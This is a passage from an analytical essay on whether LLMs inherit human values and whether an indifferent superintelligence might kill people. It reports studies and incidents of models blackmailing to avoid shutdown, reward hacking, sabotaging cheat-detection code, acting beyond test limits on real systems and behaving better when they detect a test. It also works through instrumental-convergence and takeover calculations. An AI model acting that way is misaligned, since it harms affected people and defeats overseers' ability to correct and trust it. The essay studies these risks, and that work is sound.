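Today's large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then adjust them until people approve of their answers. This training seems to bring their goals somewhat closer to ours than a paperclip maximiser's would be. But the match is imperfect, developers can't yet measure how imperfect it is, and a superintelligence trained this way might act on the goals that differ from ours.

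### How a model gets its dispositions

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict text. The network reads part of a document and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then changes the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned a great deal about what people value, because predicting what a nurse will write to a worried parent requires some grasp of what nurses and parents care about. But it has also learned how murderers confess and swindlers write letters. At this stage the network can continue a text in almost anyone's voice, so it makes little sense to ask what its own goals are.

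Next, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, and then usually ask people to choose the better of two answers, many times over. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and an algorithm adjusts the first network so that its answers score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano helped to invent. Some developers also write down the character they want the assistant to have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company made and tested these models, says that this part of training aims to make the assistant's behaviour fit a document called Claude's constitution. Such training favours helpful and considerate characters over murderers and swindlers. But raters can reward only what looks good to them, so it also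 favours telling people what they want to hear.

Finally, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests or giving a mathematical answer that matches the answer key. People choose these tasks and usually want them done, which keeps the model's goals somewhat close to ours. But the model is rewarded for passing the test by whatever means, and it usually gets no extra reward for being honest along the way. A model that finds a flaw in the test can get full marks without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. This stage can also reward strategies that no person wrote down, so human writing influences the model's behaviour less than it did at the start.

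### The case that human values come with the text

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI may acquire human values along with human knowledge. In Heylighen's account, animals have drives to stay alive, gather resources and beat their rivals because living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection removed those that did this badly. Developers and users instead selected language models for usefulness. If the electricity failed, a model would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that models have "acquired preferences" instead of inherent values, and that nothing in their history would make them want to dominate anyone.

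Heylighen illustrates how models acquire these preferences with the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is ___". Most authors condemn murder, so a model that has learned to write plausible continuations will complete the sentence with a condemnation. The model selects each word for plausibility, which already includes what authors think is decent, and it has no separate step in which it works out the facts and then consults a goal. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a very intelligent language model would look into machinery and new materials, but Heylighen thinks it would never suggest feeding people into the factory. He also thinks the many competing values in human texts restrain the model, because a plan that looks excellent by one standard will look terrible by another.

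This explains fairly well why chatbots mostly give decent answers to ordinary questions. Heylighen adds that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. That is encouraging, but it is possible to reason well about morality without caring about it, as a professor might write superbly about cruelty without being bothered by it.

Heylighen also makes a bolder claim, that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not work at all. A chess game has about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, so checking every game would mean examining 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. Real life has far more possibilities, and no computer could check them all. This difficulty is known as the frame problem. People cope because their values direct their attention to what matters, and language models cope because they have learned from people what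 matters. A machine with a single goal, he argues, would have no such guide and could not narrow down the possibilities. It could never list all the obstacles to making paperclips, which include termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

Contrary to this argument, the shortcuts a capable mind needs don't have to be ethical ones. Chess programs face the same explosion that Heylighen describes, and they beat every human player by judging positions according to how likely they are to lead to a win. A paperclip maker could similarly focus on whatever affected paperclips. It wouldn't need to remove every obstacle either. A farmer can drain a marsh without listing everything that lives in it.

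The argument also relies mainly on the first stage of training. A pure text predictor may hardly ever propose turning people into paperclips, but rewarding a model for success at tasks changes which proposals are likely. Heylighen accepts that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage reward hacking and King Midas disasters. He thinks developers have a reason not to do this, because it would also make the model less flexible and so less intelligent. Yet developers do reward success on narrow measures, because it makes models better at programming and mathematics. We have to find out by experiment how much of what a model inherits from human text survives this. Heylighen says there is no guarantee that a model will always choose the morally better option, but he points out that people don't either and that models are easier to retrain. That is a fair point as long as people notice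 the mistake and can still correct it.

### Why reward does not settle the goal

A reward is nearly always a proxy for what developers want. Social scientists use the term Goodhart's law for the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Heylighen gives the example of scientists who split one good paper into several poor ones because universities count publications. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had the task of making people happy, judged its success by counting smiles, and so filled the universe with tiny smiling faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that an AI that confused smiles with happiness would hardly be superintelligent. But an AI could know the difference and still have smiles as its goal.

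Good behaviour in training is also consistent with many different goals. Suppose developers want a model to tell the truth, so they reward it whenever a human grader accepts its answer. The grader judges 1,000 answers and makes 20 mistakes, each time rejecting a true answer and preferring a false one. A model that always told the truth would earn 980 rewards, while one that always said what the grader would accept would earn 1,000. The two would give the same answers to 980 questions, so those answers wouldn't reveal which goal a model had. On the other 20, training would reward the wrong goal. Real models are more complicated and may not have any single goal, but the example shows why more training of the same kind might not help.

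Human evolution is a similar case. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it gave them proxies for that goal, such as sexual desire and a taste for sugar. Heylighen stresses that evolution corrected the faults in these proxies over billions of years. Even so, once people were clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which widened the gap between what selection had rewarded and what people did.

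The same small flaw in a reward can matter much more when a system is more capable. If a grader judges plans well but badly overrates one in a million, a system that considers a hundred plans has only about a one in ten thousand chance of finding an overrated one. A system that considers a hundred million will find about a hundred, and it will pick one of them if they score highest. But developers can also improve their graders, perhaps with the help of AI, and a model that had really absorbed human concerns might reject an overrated plan because it was horrible. So a lot depends on how much weight the model gives those concerns when they conflict with success at the task.

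### What models choose when they have to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what models value by repeatedly asking 23 of them which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

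They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the function that converts a gap on a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks x half the time. If x is ahead by exactly the combined spread, the model picks x about 84% of the time. A model with muddled preferences would fit no such set of numbers, but the fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Larger models also had preferences more like each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because they learned from much of the same text.

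Some of these preferences were alarming. In the preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and the model's own well-being ranked above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also had stronger preferences against future changes to their values, although the researchers say this doesn't show that models actually resist such changes. It was more reassuring that more capable models, with some exceptions, had stronger preferences against gaining power by coercion.

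The exchange rate between lives is less reliable than it sounds. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N lives in a given country follows the curve U = a ln N + b, so multiplying the number of lives by ten adds about 2.3a. If a model's answers hardly depend on how many people are involved, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a rate of ten to one. GPT-4o may therefore have given too little weight to the number of lives, without placing an especially low value on American ones. It also had no way to answer that all lives matter equally.

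Models may not act on their stated preferences either. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. Models' reports about themselves may also be unreliable. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the concern it expressed most often was that its answers might not be valid, and it often said that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

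Heylighen would say that no single utility function can sum up what a language model values, because the model draws on millions of authors who disagree. The experiment suggests that one function sums up a model's stated preferences fairly well, and does so better in larger models. But both works attribute the values to human text. If that is right, the text has given models a dislike of coercion along with valuations that nobody chose and few people would endorse. Developers can change these to some extent. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even in scenarios that were not in the training data.

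### Blackmail, and cheating that spreads

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that the same executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

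The researchers admitted that the scenario was contrived. They had closed off most of the alternatives and made the means of blackmail easy to find, so a model that is good at continuing stories might just have continued this one in the obvious way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research of this kind to early studies of language in apes, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. But one result counts against the idea that the models were just continuing a story. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test, though what a model writes about its beliefs is only a rough guide to them. And if a model did learn blackmail from novels, then training on human text caused the problem, so such training can't guarantee that a model won't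 behave this way.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one kind of task to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it for success at real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Further training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but some misconduct remained when it worked on tasks by itself.

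Most of the spread disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, even though it went on cheating. A natural explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of person cheats, and became more like that person unless it had an innocent reason to cheat. This supports Heylighen's view that models pick up human associations between one act and another. It also means that these associations can make a model behave worse in general after one mistake in its training.

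### Conduct in 2026

Models have since affected real people during tests. In an exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and it was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

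Four other incidents are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after testers wrongly told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training runs and found no other case as serious. Such incidents therefore seem rare overall, though not in every setting, as the 21% figure shows.

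Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on the company's own poor security, and partly on motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". We would expect rewards for success to produce this sort of fault. The models showed no sign of hating anyone or wanting power for themselves, but they gave too little weight to the people who could be harmed.

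In ordinary work, the newer Mythos 5.1 mostly behaved well. Anthropic found it working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company, always to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic found no overt malice or long-running deception. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, argues that when recent models do scheme a little, their reasons are often well-meant and rather human, such as a wish to avoid becoming worse through bad training. If so, models have absorbed more of our values than the standard story about misaligned AI suggests. But a model that tries to steer its own training, even for good reasons, makes it harder for people to correct it if those reasons turn out to be mistaken.

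A model that behaves better can still be more dangerous if it is also more capable, because it can do more damage on the rarer occasions when it misbehaves. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the model is its best-aligned so far by a significant margin but probably also poses the greatest alignment risk. In July 2026 Anthropic still rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. By September, after the incidents came to light, it had raised its rating for the newest models to "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the same rating for the next model, Mythos 5.2, but complains that such judgements ultimately come down to "vibes".

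Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Each reason it gives is weaker than that conclusion. For instance, it considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its models' particular training produced such misalignment. Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. One possible shared flaw, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

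Models often realise they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's own figures, which come from examining the internal workings of models during audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5, released in July, was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the models' behaviour, or even whether it made them behave better or worse.

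A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could complete by cheating, with and without an opening line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single setting. Encouragingly, the newer model cheated less than the older one even without the line. But if good conduct depends this much on whether a model thinks someone is measuring it, clean audit results are weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times.

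### From present models to a superintelligence

Nobody can yet run such tests on a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that one might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. But Mythos 5's behavior in those nine runs shows that training on human text and feedback doesn't always produce a machine that puts people's interests ahead of its task. Developers may find better methods, but any guarantee would have to come from those methods, because human data alone doesn't provide it.

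Good conduct is much weaker evidence in the other direction. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.03% of *similar* situations. But no present model has been able to overpower humanity, so no test has sampled the decision that matters most. Similarly, if a cashier had been honest with small sums for years, we would trust them with the till but know less about what they would do alone in an unlocked vault. One failure in 10,000 outputs is tolerable while people can repair the damage. At the same rate, a billion outputs would include 100,000 failures, and just one might cause a disaster that nobody could repair.

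A superintelligence may also be trained with a different mix of methods than current AI. The values it learns from human text could matter less than they do now if developers rely more and more on rewards for success, or more if they keep building on human text and find graders that are harder to fool.

This makes it harder to defend the claim that extinction is nearly certain. Language models are very different from Critch and Krueger's arbitrarily generated AI. They come from a small set of possible minds, and most systems in that set know what people value and usually act on it. Defenders of the claim would have to show that these human leanings will disappear, or stop mattering, as AI becomes more capable. The trends so far are mixed. Larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment were more opposed to coercion but less willing to have their values changed, and Anthropic's newest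 model cheats less but is better at telling when it is being tested.

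## Why an AI indifferent to people might still kill them

Suppose moral insight and training both fail, and somebody builds a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. It might leave people alone, as we leave nearly all the pebbles on a beach, but it might also kill them because they are in its way or because it has a use for the things they depend on. People have driven many species extinct without hating them, often by turning their habitats into farmland.

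### Three routes from indifference to death

The simplest way an indifferent AI might kill people is by taking what they need to live. Almost any very large project uses land, water, energy and minerals, which people also need. Yudkowsky once remarked that an AI need not hate you to find another use for your atoms, but human bodies contain little useful material, and people would starve for lack of farmland long before an AI needed it.

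An AI could also kill people to stop them from switching it off, changing its goals, or building a second superintelligence with different goals. A second superintelligence would be a far more dangerous opponent than people are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes a passage in which Bostrom mentions both reasons for killing people: they might be threats to an AI, and they certainly "constitute physical resources".

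Finally, people could die as a side effect. People who dammed rivers for electricity stopped salmon from reaching their spawning grounds, though they had nothing against salmon. Machines don't need breathable air, food or mild weather. If an AI built enough industry, it could change the atmosphere or the climate until people could no longer live on Earth.

These routes would kill different numbers of people. To remove a threat, an AI only has to disarm the people who could carry it out, which might leave humanity disempowered but alive. Losing the world's farmland or a habitable climate would kill nearly everyone. The danger from each route also depends on how powerful the AI is. People pose the greatest threat to an AI only slightly stronger than humanity, but attacking them would be very risky for it. A vastly stronger AI has little to fear from people, but it can build on a scale that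 leaves them nowhere to live.

### Why different goals favour the same means

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system that plans well will adopt them as means to whatever goal it has, even if its designer did not put them in.

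Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, adds that if the robot expects its maker to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the maker, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

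Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and its usual form. He argued that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and gaining resources. For example, more energy and better machines could help an AI whether its final goal is to calculate digits of π or to make paperclips.

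Bostrom's "therefore" is open to question. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him get many of the things he wants, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather spend the time in other ways. Something can be useful to have without being worth what you give up to get it. Even if a superintelligence could get almost anything easily, doing so could still have drawbacks, depending on what it wanted. For an AI that wanted to calculate digits of π without interruption, any interruption would be a drawback. To predict when an agent would take resources, we need a model that includes these drawbacks.

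### A world divided into regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built such a model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). The model's world is divided into regions, each in some state. An agent has resources, which can include matter, energy or technology. At every step, it splits them among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available. An action can change the state of its region, use up resources or produce new ones.

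The agent stops after a finite number of steps and scores the result by adding up how much it values the final state of each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Suppose an AI follows whichever plan has the highest total value. It is indifferent to the region where people live if it gives every possible state of that region the same value. A thriving city there would then add as much to the total as a desert, and the AI would act in the region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

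Their main theorem gives a condition under which the agent will take resources from h. Let u be the best total the agent could achieve in the other regions without taking anything from h. Suppose the agent can get resources from h in a way that at least replaces whatever it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it. If those resources would let the agent achieve more than u elsewhere, then *every* best plan takes resources from h. This is because a plan that takes nothing from h can achieve at most u elsewhere, and h adds the same amount to the score whatever happens there, so the plan that takes the resources scores higher.

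Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region holds a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (burnt). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions.

Suppose there are two regions with ten bits each. The agent cares only about the first, which starts as ten 0s. People live in the second, which has five 1s and five 0s in a pattern they like. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the people's region alone, the best it can do is burn five of its own bits and use the energy to turn the other five into 1s, for a score of u = 5. If it burns all ten of the people's bits instead, it can turn all ten of its own into 1s and score 10. Since 10 is more than 5, the theorem applies, and in this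 case the best plan turns all ten of the people's bits into Xs.

A little concern for people may not change this. If the agent values each 1 in the people's region at a tenth of one of its own, leaving that region alone scores 5.5, and burning it all still scores 10. A further theorem shows that the agent will still take something if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in h, by its own valuation. Even a lot of concern could go wrong in this world. If the agent values each 1 in the people's region at twice one of its own, it will burn nothing there, but it will destroy the pattern people liked by turning all the 0s into 1s.

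The general theorem guarantees only that every best plan takes something from the people's region, which could be as little as a bucket of seawater. The agent in the example takes everything because it has a use for every bit and each is equally easy to burn. Whether a real AI's best plan would kill people depends on how many resources the AI could use and how hard they would be to get.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an AI would gain far more resources from the Earth than it would use up in taking them. By their figures, each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living things on it hold roughly another hundred million joules, about as much as ten days of sunlight. In their model, abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to make an AI leave humanity alone, as the physicist Frank Tipler had argued they would be. A mining company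 with one very rich mine will still work a poorer one if it is profitable, and an AI with solar panels in the asteroid belt could still gain by covering the Earth with them too. For the same reason, the agent in the model trades with people only as long as trading yields more than taking.

The model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that regions affect each other only through the resources they provide, that nothing can damage the agent unless the modeller adds that threat by hand, and that the agent always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems have to approximate, but argue that a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximised its goal would probably also strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. This applies only to systems that try to achieve their goal as fully as possible, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say we could try to build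 AI that doesn't.

David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model stipulates how much the agent values each region. Human designers might make the agent place a very high value on the region where people live, and it would then move resources there. That would help people only if the agent also valued the right things in that region. But Thorstad calls what the model implies about an indifferent agent plausible, though hardly new. He compares it to how he treats coffee beans: their welfare matters little to him, and he grinds them to powder every morning.

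### Counting possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove something about most goals, not just one agent's goal. Thorstad (2026) explains their theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a certain reward. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might face. Turner and colleagues proved that if one choice leads to all the kinds of future that another does, and possibly more, then it is the better choice under at least as many ways of distributing the rewards as the other is.

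For example, suppose an agent can either let people shut it down for good or stay on and settle in state A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to these four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. Staying on is therefore best in the other 18, or 75% of cases. If the agent could settle in any of 99 states instead of three, staying on would be best in 99% of cases.

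The theorem does not show that a real AI is 99% likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad demonstrates this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most ways of distributing the rewards favour going there. If this would work on a real AI, the danger is easy to fix. Otherwise, the AI would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and that having more of them makes no difference, which means the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

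Thorstad also argues that we can't treat every rearrangement of an agent's values as equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. His upbringing gave him his values, and training may similarly make an AI much more likely to have some values than others. This is a convincing objection to reading the counts as probabilities. The theorems also concern shutdown and keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense.

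### What follows if the goals are random

For the sake of argument, Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence will have desires and that, unless people design them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what a perfectly rational agent with such desires, whom he calls Sia, would probably do. In a single choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, however useful one of them may look to us. For example, if all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would only delay her.

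Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can choose between outcomes *a* and *b* if she keeps her present desires, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. There are then three possible futures: *a* or *b* with her present desires, and *a* with new ones. If her valuations of these futures are independent draws from the same distribution, the best is one of the first two with probability 2/3. Finally, she is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later, for a similar reason. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, today's is her favourite only one time in ten.

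None of these is a bias towards killing people or even towards staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If she sticks to plans made in advance, the bias towards having more choices makes her much more likely to play. Killing everyone might also leave a lot to chance, since people would fight back, and it might leave Sia with fewer choices afterwards. Gallow adds that an option can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

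Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to Bostrom. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. Staying on is usually such a position, because an agent that stays on can still do nothing, which leads to much the same outcomes as being off. The apparent conflict with Gallow comes from different assumptions. Gallow's Sia may care about staying on in itself, whereas Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome.

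Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases we can't always say which choice gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with three of the four outcomes should choose the first position, where it can rule out the fourth and be certain of success, instead of having a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome should choose the second position, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we can't predict which kind of power it would want.

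The important exception is absolute power, which would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked, so no position could be better for any goal. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it would require large sacrifices. His results predict much less in a world of many rivals where nobody could hope to dominate. They are therefore most informative about an AI that could overpower humanity, which is the AI that premise 4 of the argument describes.

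### How much power an AI would want

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. This stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some goals so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Nearly everyone wants some power, at least in the form of more money, but few people rob banks and fewer still try to rule the world. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could similarly value power without valuing it enough to sacrifice everyone else.

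Thorstad doubts that training will produce such ruthless systems. He asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan, but a model's answers in conversation are limited evidence of how it will act when it has a task to finish. Claude Mythos 5 could presumably have explained why it was wrong to affect real people during the British hacking exercise, but in some runs it affected them anyway.

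The bank example is a good reply to the claim that almost every AI would seize power, but it is weaker for an indifferent AI, which by definition lacks the concern for others that stops Thorstad from stealing. He gives reasons to think that developers may never build such an AI, which make catastrophe less likely. If somebody did build one, only its other aims, the resources required and the chance of failure would restrain it from seizing power.

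Even then, an AI that wanted only to finish a small task quickly might need few resources. But as the example of counting paperclips shows, a small task can become a large one if the AI wants to be as certain as possible that it has succeeded. How far an indifferent AI would go therefore depends on whether its goals include a stopping point, which indifference alone doesn't determine.

A different objection challenges the idea that an AI would protect its own goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to the goals you have, does not require agents to preserve those goals. Someone who gives up on becoming a pianist and then stops practising isn't failing at anything they still want. On this view, an AI that let people change its goal might be making no mistake, because by the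 time the old goal suffered, the AI would no longer have it.

This is a real problem for anyone who says that rationality *forbids* a change of goals. But before the change, an AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible in the future can foresee that letting people change its goal would mean fewer paperclips, so preventing the change serves the goal it still has. Gallow's finding that random desires are often more likely to favour their own preservation also supports this. If Southan, Ward and Semler are nevertheless right, an AI would have less reason to remove people who wanted to retrain it, but it could still take resources or make the planet uninhabitable to pursue whatever goals it had at the time.

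### A conflict that does not depend on random goals

Many of these disputes concern how to spread probabilities over possible goals. Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to derive a conflict between people and AI without doing so. Suppose an AI has a goal that takes time to achieve, and people can switch the AI off or redirect it before it finishes. Let X be how much of its goal the AI expects to achieve if nobody interferes, v the probability that people interfere, and L how much it expects to lose if they do. It can then expect to achieve

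X − vL.

If an AI could achieve 100 units of its goal without interference, and there is a 10% chance that people will interfere and reduce that by 60, it can expect to achieve 94. If the chance of interference fell to 5%, it could expect 97. The AI would do better if people were less likely to interfere, whether its goal was to make paperclips or calculate digits of π.

This holds only under certain conditions. If the AI thinks that people would correct its mistakes, it may gain from letting them interfere. The argument also doesn't apply if the AI can hand its task over to something that no longer needs the AI. And if its goal is human welfare, killing everyone would defeat that goal, although the AI could still gain by making sure that the few people able to switch it off never did. Clark admits that these conditions make the result almost true by definition. But that also makes it hard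 to dispute, and Gallow's worries about how to choose a random goal don't affect it.

Clark also concedes that an AI with an incentive to kill people might not do it. It could accept the risk of interference, make itself too useful to switch off, or influence the people in charge. Either of the last two might take fewer resources than violence. To compare these options, Clark weighs what the AI would gain from success against the resources the attempt would use and what the AI would lose if the attempt provoked people into stopping it.

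In the example above, the risk of interference lowers the AI's expected result by 6 units (10% of 60). Suppose it could try to end all human interference, that the attempt uses no resources, and that it could manage without people. If it succeeds, it gains 6 units. If it fails, people shut it down and it achieves nothing, so it loses the 94 units it could have expected. With a 90% chance of success, it loses 4 units on average by trying (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 94). With a 99% chance, it gains 5. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 94%. If the AI depended on people for electricity and repairs, and losing them lowered its result by 20 units, even certain success would leave it 14 units worse off.

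So the same incentive can lead to peace or violence, depending on numbers that nobody knows for a real superintelligence. Greater ability would tend to make the AI more likely to succeed and less dependent on people, both of which make violence more attractive. But it might also make people less able to interfere, so the AI would gain less from removing them. Even when the AI would benefit from removing people, it need only remove those who could stop it, and Clark's argument gives it no reason to kill the rest.

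### Which results bear on "possible" and which on "likely"

Humanity's survival isn't guaranteed if even one case of extinction is possible, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe what such a case could look like. The AI is indifferent to people, it gains more than it loses by using what keeps them alive, and nobody can stop it. Their theorem doesn't prove that these conditions could all hold at once on the real Earth, but none of them obviously rules out another.

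Gallow's own results also support this weak claim. He proves that in any realistic decision, every available act is the best one under infinitely many possible desires. He also finds that an agent with random desires and n options chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This minimum is 25% with three options but only about one in 500,000 with twenty. It hardly shows that extinction is likely, but if killing everyone is among the options, rationality alone can't rule it out.

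The theorems of Turner and colleagues, and the work of Gallow and Tarsney, don't settle whether extinction is likely. They describe what agents would tend to do if their goals were drawn at random or entirely unknown. But developers don't draw goals at random, and Thorstad is right that anyone who calls catastrophe likely has to argue that training will produce goals ruthless enough to cause it. It would also be a mistake to treat the failure of these arguments to show that extinction is likely as evidence of safety. Gallow himself says we need empirical work on what future systems will want, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

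If an AI is indifferent to people, the likelihood of extinction depends largely on how much more it would gain by using the Earth in ways people could not survive than by leaving us alone. A small advantage in keeping people around could outweigh a slight gain and lead the AI to spare us, but very little would protect us if it stood to gain a great deal.

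## Whether trade and mutual dependence would protect people

An AI that cares nothing for people might still have reason to keep them alive. A farmer with no affection for a cow will feed it as long as it gives milk. Economists have long studied how weak people survive alongside rulers and bandits who could kill them, and much of what they found doesn't depend on goodwill. If the same incentives restrained every indifferent superintelligence, they would guarantee that people could survive alongside one.

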